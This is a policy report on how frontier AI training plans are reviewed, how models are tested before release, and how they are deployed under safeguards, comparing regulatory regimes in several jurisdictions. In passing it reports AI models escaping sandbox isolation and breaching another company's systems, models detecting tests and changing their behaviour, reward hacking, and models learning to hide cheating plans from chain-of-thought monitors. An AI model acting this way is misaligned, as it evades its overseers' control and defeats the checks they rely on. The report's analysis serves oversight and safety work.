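# Reviewing AI training plans, testing models before release and deploying them under safeguards

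## What the three instruments are and why they act before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, researchers, governments and the companies themselves have proposed ways to check these models before the public can use them, and this report covers three of them. In training-plan review, someone who can object examines a planned or ongoing training run, the capabilities the developer expects and the precautions it intends to take. Pre-deployment evaluation is structured testing of a model before anyone releases or uses it. Safeguarded deployment means releasing a model only if stated safeguards are in place and have been shown to work. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a capable model causes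 harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or limiting who has access.

### From training run to release

Developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text and other data as the computer adjusts a vast set of internal numbers called weights. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it according to its scores. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says that in mid-2023 the company saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up "reasoning models", which are pretrained models that learn to work through a problem in their own chain of thought. In February 2026, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* described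 capability gains as coming increasingly from this later training. A review that examines only the pretraining plan therefore misses the stage at which much of the new capability appears.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often well before public release. Outsiders rarely see this stage. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. OpenAI staff can give such a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use shapes later releases, because a company that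 speeds up its research with its best model is deciding, out of public view, which systems the public will get next and how soon.

A developer can release a model to the public in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a product or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests), or it can publish the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts the company's precautions by stage. During research, the company contains the model in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Once staff start using the model, the company monitors it closely and tests its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. At external release, the company protects against misuse at scale.

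### Where the proposals came from

The idea of placing checks along this path took shape over about eight months of 2023. In February, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was important for efforts like its own to submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. It was more tentative about training, writing that at some point it may be important to "get independent review before starting to train ...". It also wanted public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or withdraw one from use. It did not name a reviewer or say when review before training would become important.

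Three months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing models both for dangerous capabilities and for the inclination to use them harmfully. The paper, whose contributors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, focused on harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tied the test results to decisions about whether and how to train a model, whether and how to deploy it, what to report to outsiders, and how tightly to secure it. Before this, a developer could run a safety test and publish the score without any decision depending on it. Under the proposed scheme, a bad enough result is a reason to delay a training run or pause one already under way.

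The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) followed in October, just before Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit. It set out nine groups of practices, with a detailed list of what a developer might tell a government before, during and after training. The government offered these voluntary practices as a "potential menu" and said it was not mandating any combination of policies.

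By early December 2026, AI companies had put some of these measures into practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure model weights and improve alignment. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI says it requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model works as an agent. The companies took these steps on their own initiative, and neither step, as reported, gives an outsider a veto.

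### Who submits what, and which decision follows

Training-plan review centres on something like a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer submits it before pretraining and, if the review is to keep up with how developers now work, again around long reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for mandatory safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but acknowledges that safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power are still an aspiration.

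The UK government's list gives a fair idea of what the file contains. It includes a general description of the model and its intended uses, the maximum computing power the developer plans to use, where that computing power is and who provides it, and a description of the training data. It also includes the dangerous capabilities the developer predicts, its plans for testing, and an overall argument that the run is low-risk enough to carry out. The file goes to a government authority, which then receives updates at each evaluation checkpoint. Shevlane and colleagues go further, suggesting that in a mature regime a potentially risky run could require the approval of an outside auditor or a regulator. The power to withhold approval would make that body a reviewer of the plan rather than just a recipient of the developer's justification.

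Since the model does not exist yet, the file is based on forecasts. Developers test weaker related models, either the previous generation or small experimental versions, and extrapolate how worrying properties grow with size. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the hope of finding scaling laws that predict harmful capabilities from the training data, the algorithm and the amount of computing. If the forecast looks bad, the developer can stop to find out why the problem arose, change the data, the training tasks or the design, or train a smaller model than planned. In advice that sounds mundane but is probably important, Shevlane and colleagues also suggest that developers keep other useful work ready for computers left idle by a pause, and avoid promising customers or investors a particular model on a particular date.

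Pre-deployment evaluation requires access to the model itself. The developer gives this access to its own testers and, ideally, to independent third-party evaluators, which may be public or private. Some of these are embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that OpenAI signed agreements for such arrangements with four organisations in November 2026. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers draw out its best performance, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. A model may be able to write an attack on a computer network but almost never be inclined to, or it may be inclined to but unable.

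Capability results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe, so the UK government paper recommends giving outside testers enough time, the means to train the model further, and a version without its safety mitigations. The findings go into a risk assessment for whoever decides whether the model is safe to deploy at all and which guardrails it needs. This may be the developer's management or, in stronger versions of the proposal, a regulator. Shevlane and colleagues would also consider such tests before internal deployment, notably where a model will write code for AI researchers.

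Safeguarded deployment sets the guardrails under which a model is released. It works best with a capability threshold, which is a level of capability, set in advance, that triggers further precautions. In the UK government version, the developer tells the authorities when a model has reached a threshold and which mitigations it proposes. The developer then puts those mitigations in place, assesses the residual risk (the risk that remains with them working) and reports again before deployment. The outcome is usually a set of terms covering who may use the model, which functions they can use and how quickly access widens. Small or reversible releases come before large or irreversible ones.

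OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) shows the first half of that process. The company concluded that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This designation required stronger safeguards. Developers tend to layer safeguards so that one failure does less damage, a practice the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. One layer is monitoring, and its usefulness depends on the model's monitorability, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions.

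### The case for acting early

All of this takes time, and a government could instead let companies release what they like and act against them when something goes wrong. The argument against waiting has three premises, all of which must hold.

The case for acting before release starts from the claim that some harms cannot be undone afterwards. Published weights are the clearest case, because nobody can recall them and, as the UK government paper notes, users may be able to remove the safeguards and add dangerous capabilities. A model that stays on its developer's servers can also be copied, though more slowly. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training a second model on the first one's outputs, so that the copy gains the skills without the protections. The first model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for this. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers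 recovered that reasoning in 54.0% of attempts on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The tests measured whether attackers could recover the reasoning, not whether they could build a working copy from it, but the higher figure is for a model already on the market.

OpenAI, by contrast, has argued that developers learn how to make AI safe largely by putting systems into use and observing what happens. It made this argument in its 2023 statement and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, again more recently. That seems right for a model behind an API, which its developer can adjust or withdraw. It is a much weaker reason for publishing weights, because the developer cannot use what it learns afterwards to fix the copies already in circulation.

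The argument also assumes that tests can reveal the danger in time. Astra is some support for this, since OpenAI suspected the capability, ran more evaluations and reached its conclusion before release. The usual objection is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. The problem is most serious for propensity evaluations, which are meant to show what a model does of its own accord.

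A check before release can also come too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations that the company was running in July 2026 on models with reduced safeguards, to see the full extent of the risk. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The evaluations revealed the danger by causing harm, so a check that began when the models were ready for testing would have come too late. This is a reason for training-plan review to cover the conditions of testing as well as those of training.

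Finally, someone must have both the power and the will to act on a bad result. Companies have the power. In September 2026, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training slipped past its network isolation, IT之家 reported. The worry is that competition will weaken their will to act. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* raised this early by imagining an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. Thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* similarly points out that the major developers already test before release, but nothing guarantees that the tests will constrain them. The record so far gives grounds for both hope and scepticism. Anthropic delayed a training run, but in the same month ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development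 amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that it was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. A pause of days or weeks is good evidence that a company can stop, but weak evidence that it would stop for a year.

### Licences, liability and bans

If one of these premises fails, a different policy starts to look better. If every serious harm were reversible, for example, liability, which makes a company pay for damage after the fact, might do nearly as well at less cost. California is trying this approach in its lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A suit can change how a company treats its next model, but it cannot retrieve weights, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. thezvi calls liability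 a vital tool but holds that it is not enough alone, because the incentives it gives companies are misaligned. The three instruments are compatible with liability, because passing a review need not exempt a company from later claims.

If instead the harms were irreversible and the tests worthless, that would be an argument for a ban, which forbids an activity whatever evidence the developer brings. OpenAI rejected a permanent stop in 2023 as neither possible nor desirable, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says much the same even of a pause. Review, evaluation and safeguarded release all leave the developer a way to gain approval, through better evidence or stronger protections. But if a reviewer demands proof that nobody yet knows how to produce, the developer faces a ban in practice until the science improves.

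A company licence applies to the firm, whereas the three instruments apply to a particular training run, model or release. To grant a licence, a regulator decides whether an organisation is competent and secure enough to build frontier models. The licence then covers whatever the organisation builds until it lapses or the regulator revokes it. Under the three instruments, a developer with a spotless record can still have a training plan turned down, and approval of one model does not extend to its successor. A government could combine the two approaches by making the reviews a condition of the licence, but a licence alone would leave the next model's capabilities unexamined, and those change fastest.

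## Which models the existing rules cover and what they require

All three instruments need a rule that determines which models they apply to. Most of the laws written so far use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union (EU) sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The US federal government instead uses a secret test of hacking ability, and China's rules depend mainly on whether the public can use the service. The choice of measure also affects how early a review can start. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, but can test a model's abilities only once the model exists.

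### Counting the operations

For most models that learn from text, a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations and N is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, but it is accurate enough to tell whether most models are above or below a legal threshold.

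Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations. That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of California's, so the developer would face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's. To cross California's threshold, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same data, or about 42 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters.

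The number of operations can also be calculated from the hardware. If a developer runs 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% of that speed, they will perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 65 days. An outsider who knows the size of a data centre and the length of a run can therefore check a developer's figure without seeing the model.

For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token and is trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than half of the EU threshold, although the model is two and a half times as large as the one above.

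### What the count misses

Compute was a reasonable proxy for capability when developers improved their models mostly by making pretraining bigger. It is a worse one now that much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. California's definition counts compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, but an operation there may not add the same amount of capability as an operation in pretraining. A developer could make a model much better at finding software flaws while adding only a few per cent to the total that the law counts.

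Training compute also excludes the computation a model does when someone uses it. Our example model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to produce one token. If it generates 10,000 reasoning tokens before answering, it uses about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations, and if it generates a million, about 8 × 10¹⁷. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one can't, but the model's training compute is the same in both cases.

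A small model trained on a large one's outputs can also be more capable than you would expect from its own training compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, tries to address this in its 2025 guidelines by counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. That seems right in principle, though this compute is much harder for an outsider to check than the size of a data centre.

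A compute threshold is still useful because it is easy to apply and is almost the only test that works before training. But it probably works better as a trigger for closer review than as a measure of danger, and rules that rely on it need some way to cover capable models that fall below it.

### Six regimes compared

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

| Regime | Models covered | Before or during training | Before release | Power to block |
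|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, or ones the Commission designates | Notice to the Commission; under the Code, a safety framework and interim tests | Evaluation and risk mitigation; under the Code, a report to the AI Office | No prior approval, but the Commission can order restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework; no filing for each run | A public transparency report | None |
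| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models the director of the National Security Agency designates after a classified cyber test | Optional consultation on models under development | Optional government access for up to 30 days | None |
| White House Accord | Frontier models of six signatory companies | Voluntary monitoring of capabilities and alignment | No separate step; an outside auditor checks the controls | None outside the company |
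| China's generative AI measures | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Rules on training data; no filing of plans | Security assessment and filing | Yes, in practice |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Under Article 52, a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, which allows the law to cover a small but dangerous model, using criteria such as benchmark results, the quality of the training data and the number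 of business users.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Since the estimate needs only the planned sizes of the model and its training data, notice may be due before pretraining starts. This notice is the closest the Act itself comes to training-plan review, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply before training.

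Articles 53 and 54 set out the duties for general-purpose models in general, including technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content and an EU representative for companies outside the EU. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack.

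The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns these broad duties into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and estimates when its models will reach the next level. It runs lighter tests at set points during development, then a full assessment before release covering four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It commits to go ahead with development or release only if it finds the risks acceptable. It also sends a model report to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, by the time the model goes on the market.

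The developer itself judges acceptability. The report may arrive as late as the day of release, so the AI Office may read the evidence only after the public has the model.

Articles 91 to 93 allow the Commission to demand documents from a developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026. They are the strongest in any Western regime so far, though a recall has little effect once the developer has published the model's weights.

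### California and New York

California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and the bill would have forbidden release if the risk was unreasonable. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected, among other things, that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous.

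SB 53, which he signed a year later, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the prohibition. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the bargain behind the law is that companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold. Most duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

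These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply, how they use outside assessors and how they protect their model weights. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

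A large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the company's risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal deployment, normally every three months. This requirement is unusual, since most regimes barely regulate models that stay inside the company. The company must report serious safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

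SB 53 does not require official approval for a training run or a release. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. The law will probably have its main effect through the commitments companies publish, which journalists, investors and courts can hold them to. People still disagree about how detailed those commitments must be.

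New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law follows SB 53 closely and omits the prohibition. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

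Illinois has a comparable law that also requires safety audits. But Congress may override some of these state laws. In June 2026, the law firm Pillsbury reported on a bipartisan discussion draft that would set up a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

### The US federal government

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the US government about any planned or ongoing training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The reports covered security during training, who held the weights and the results of safety tests. The order gave the government no power to stop a run. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the marketing news site PPC Land reports, and no federal rule has since required advance notice of a training run.

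His own order, Executive Order 14409, came 17 months later, on 2 June 2026, after models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos had proved able to find and exploit serious software flaws at scale. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several departments and agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet that threshold.

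The order also called for a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model under development is likely to count as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early to strengthen their defences.

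In the order's text, the 30-day period comes before release to those trusted partners, though press accounts often describe it as coming before public release. The government could therefore see a model well over a month before the public does. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week or nothing. Industry helped shorten the limit. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, the draft had allowed up to 90 days, and companies objected that such a long review would delay their products.

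Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (Mondaq, 2026) suggests that taking part may become close to compulsory anyway, because a company that refuses risks harming its reputation and drawing the attention of national security officials. That is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. The administration finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but then kept it private. Fortune (2026) found that the public and much of the industry did not know which models it included, where the thresholds lay or who the trusted partners were. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of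 WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished the next day (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Testing capability directly fixes one problem with compute thresholds, since a model that hacks well can be covered even if it took little compute to train, and one that doesn't can be left out even if it took a lot. But the benchmark measures only cyber ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under the rules. The secrecy is also a drawback. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no qualified outsider in a position to catch mistakes. There are good reasons to keep test questions about hacking secret, but it is less clear why the framework's rules should be secret too.

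Separate voluntary agreements let federal testers evaluate unreleased models. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026).

### The White House Accord

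On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The Accord has no compute threshold or capability test, and its coverage depends on who signed. Microsoft, for example, has a federal testing agreement but did not sign the Accord.

The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and for any tendency to break into systems. An internal team makes sure these controls work, an independent external auditor assesses them, and an independent board committee receives the reports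 and makes sure the company fixes the problems reported. The Accord leaves legislation for later, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

The commitment to monitor models during training goes further than Order 14409. But the auditor checks whether the company's controls operate as the company intended, not whether a model is safe to release. A company with weak controls that work as designed could therefore get a clean report. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two clean reports may not mean the same thing.

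After meeting officials on 3 December, the Accord's signatories agreed that by the end of the month they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably audit against. The signatories had also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

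### China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where a service usually needs state acceptance before public release. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Most popular chatbots seem to qualify. Although the Measures call this step a filing, in practice the Cyberspace Administration of China treats a completed filing as a condition of launch, so it can hold a service back by not accepting its filing.

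The measures set rules for training data, such as requiring that it come from lawful sources, and officials can inspect a provider and ask about its data and algorithms. The measures do not require a developer to submit a plan before a training run, and they do not cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally.

A technical document from February 2024 indicates what the assessment involves. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Most of these risks concern what the model writes, such as political subversion, discrimination or the disclosure of private information, so a model could give acceptable answers to nearly all the questions and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Carvao sees a similar motive behind the Chinese and American systems,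 since in both the state wants to see a model before it is too late to act, but he notes that China's is tied to censorship.

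## Reviewing a training plan before and during the run

None of these six regimes makes a developer wait for permission before training a model. A regulator who wanted to review training plans would have to design the filing largely from scratch, drawing on what companies have volunteered and what researchers have proposed. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) is a good place to start. The quoted phrase comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. They agreed to assess risks before and during training, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, what they could not safely publish.

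### What goes into the filing

Belfield's list covers the run's dates, compute, data, expected capabilities, monitoring, data centres, security and testers. It dates from January 2025, and a filing written now would also need to describe the reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks, tools and scoring that the model learns from) and how the developer will contain the model while it trains in them. A full filing might look like this.

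| Part | What the developer states | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and dates | Planned operations for each stage, start and end dates, location of the data centre | Check the figures against one another |
| Data | Main sources, amount of biological sequence data, protection against tampering | Look for data that could teach a dangerous skill |
| Capability forecast | Expected level in each risk area, with probabilities | Decide which safeguards the run needs from the first day |
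| Reinforcement-learning environments | Types of task, available tools, scoring method | Inspect a sample for tasks that teach attacks or reward cheating |
| Containment | Sandboxes, network connections, staff who can change them | Have someone try to break out |
| Security of the weights | Physical, staff and network protections | Compare them with the likely attackers |
| Test points | Timing of tests, names of testers, time allowed | Reserve testers and check that they have enough time |
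| Stopping conditions | Events that halt the run, people who can halt it, conditions for restarting | Compare them with the run's records |

The first few entries help a reviewer catch mistakes or concealment, because compute, duration, data and capability should be in rough proportion. Suppose a developer plans to use 100,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second but runs at 40% of that speed on average. The total is about 2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the developer reports only 5 × 10²⁵, the reviewer can ask what the other three quarters of the capacity is for.

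The capability forecast is harder to check. Belfield asks for the expected level and whether it will approach a risk threshold, but a probability would be more useful, since "we expect to stay below the threshold" could mean a 1% chance of crossing it or a 40% chance. The difference affects the run itself because OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for systems with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. A developer that sees a 15% chance of reaching Critical should probably build the stronger containment before training starts, because the model could cross the threshold partway through. With written probabilities, a reviewer can also check after several runs whether a company's forecasts are accurate.

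Some readers need only part of the file. Governments want warning so they can prepare their cyber defences and public services, and testers want to know when to have staff ready. The public can later use the forecast and testing plan to check whether the company did what it promised. Belfield suggests that a company publicly state whether its security protections are adequate but give the details only to trusted bodies, since a full description would help attackers.

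Commercial secrecy is the harder problem. Disclosing dates and compute could reveal a company's costs and help rivals time their own releases. Belfield wants developers and governments to weigh this risk against the public benefit of disclosing each item, and notes that some secrets will come out regardless. A data centre that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide and makes economic sense mainly for frontier training. Belfield also argues that filing would add little work, because companies already have the information. This argument is convincing for dates and compute, but less so for a careful capability forecast, which may take weeks of experiments.

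### What the reviewer can decide

A reviewer can approve the plan, attach conditions, require checkpoints or delay the run. Outright approval makes sense when the run closely resembles an earlier one that went well and the forecast is far below every threshold. Reviewers should probably approve these routine plans quickly so they have more time for difficult ones.

Approval with conditions suits a plan with a fault that the developer can fix without redesigning the model. The reviewer might require the developer to close a network connection, drop a set of hacking tasks or reduce the number of people who can copy the weights. The developer may still be able to keep its schedule, but someone has to check that it has met the conditions. A written assurance that containment works is weak evidence compared with a test that makes a serious attempt to escape.

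Checkpoints are a better fit if the main problem is uncertainty about what the model will be able to do. The run begins, but the developer must test the model at set points and continue only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI's first safety framework called for tests at least every time effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reason to test this often, according to *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, is that a model's risks could conceivably change within a threefold increase in compute or less, since models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt had emerged fully over a fivefold increase.

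Even testing each time compute doubles leaves large gaps. In a run that ends at 10²⁶ operations, the last three tests would come at 2.5 × 10²⁵, 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so half the computing would happen between the last two tests, when the model is most capable. The rule also works poorly for reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of skill with relatively little compute. Testing every few days, or whenever the model's score on a quick test jumps, would make more sense there.

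Delay is the most burdensome option, and it is most justified when the plan lacks a safeguard the run needs from the start, such as protection of the weights, since nobody can undo a theft. The reviewer should tell the developer what it must do to end the delay. Companies have accepted that inadequate safeguards can be a reason to stop. The three company policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* all set conditions for halting development if the company's mitigations cannot manage the risks.

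For now, company executives make these decisions. In September, OpenAI called for international technical standards on frontier AI but said they would not automatically create licensing or approval requirements, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

### OpenAI's guidelines for reinforcement learning

The most detailed public template for a training review is the set of guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026. They describe the safety documentation OpenAI wants before any frontier reinforcement-learning run starts or continues. A full safety case would be harder to write for training than for release. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to deployment in a given context, but a model in training keeps changing while the argument is supposed to remain valid.

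The technical part covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The main worry in alignment training is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing the task as intended. Rewarding this during training teaches the model to do it more. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to find and repair faulty tasks, and wants graders (the programs that score the model) to penalise attempts to cheat. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.

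Automated graders should also not see the model's chain of thought. If a grader marks a model down for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to cheat without writing down the plan. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then lose its best evidence.

For containment, the guidelines recommend several layers of protection around the sandboxes and the research systems that host them. Developers should use versions of the model saved during training to attack these systems and find the gaps, after analysing whether the exercise is safe. They should also store records of what the agents do in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

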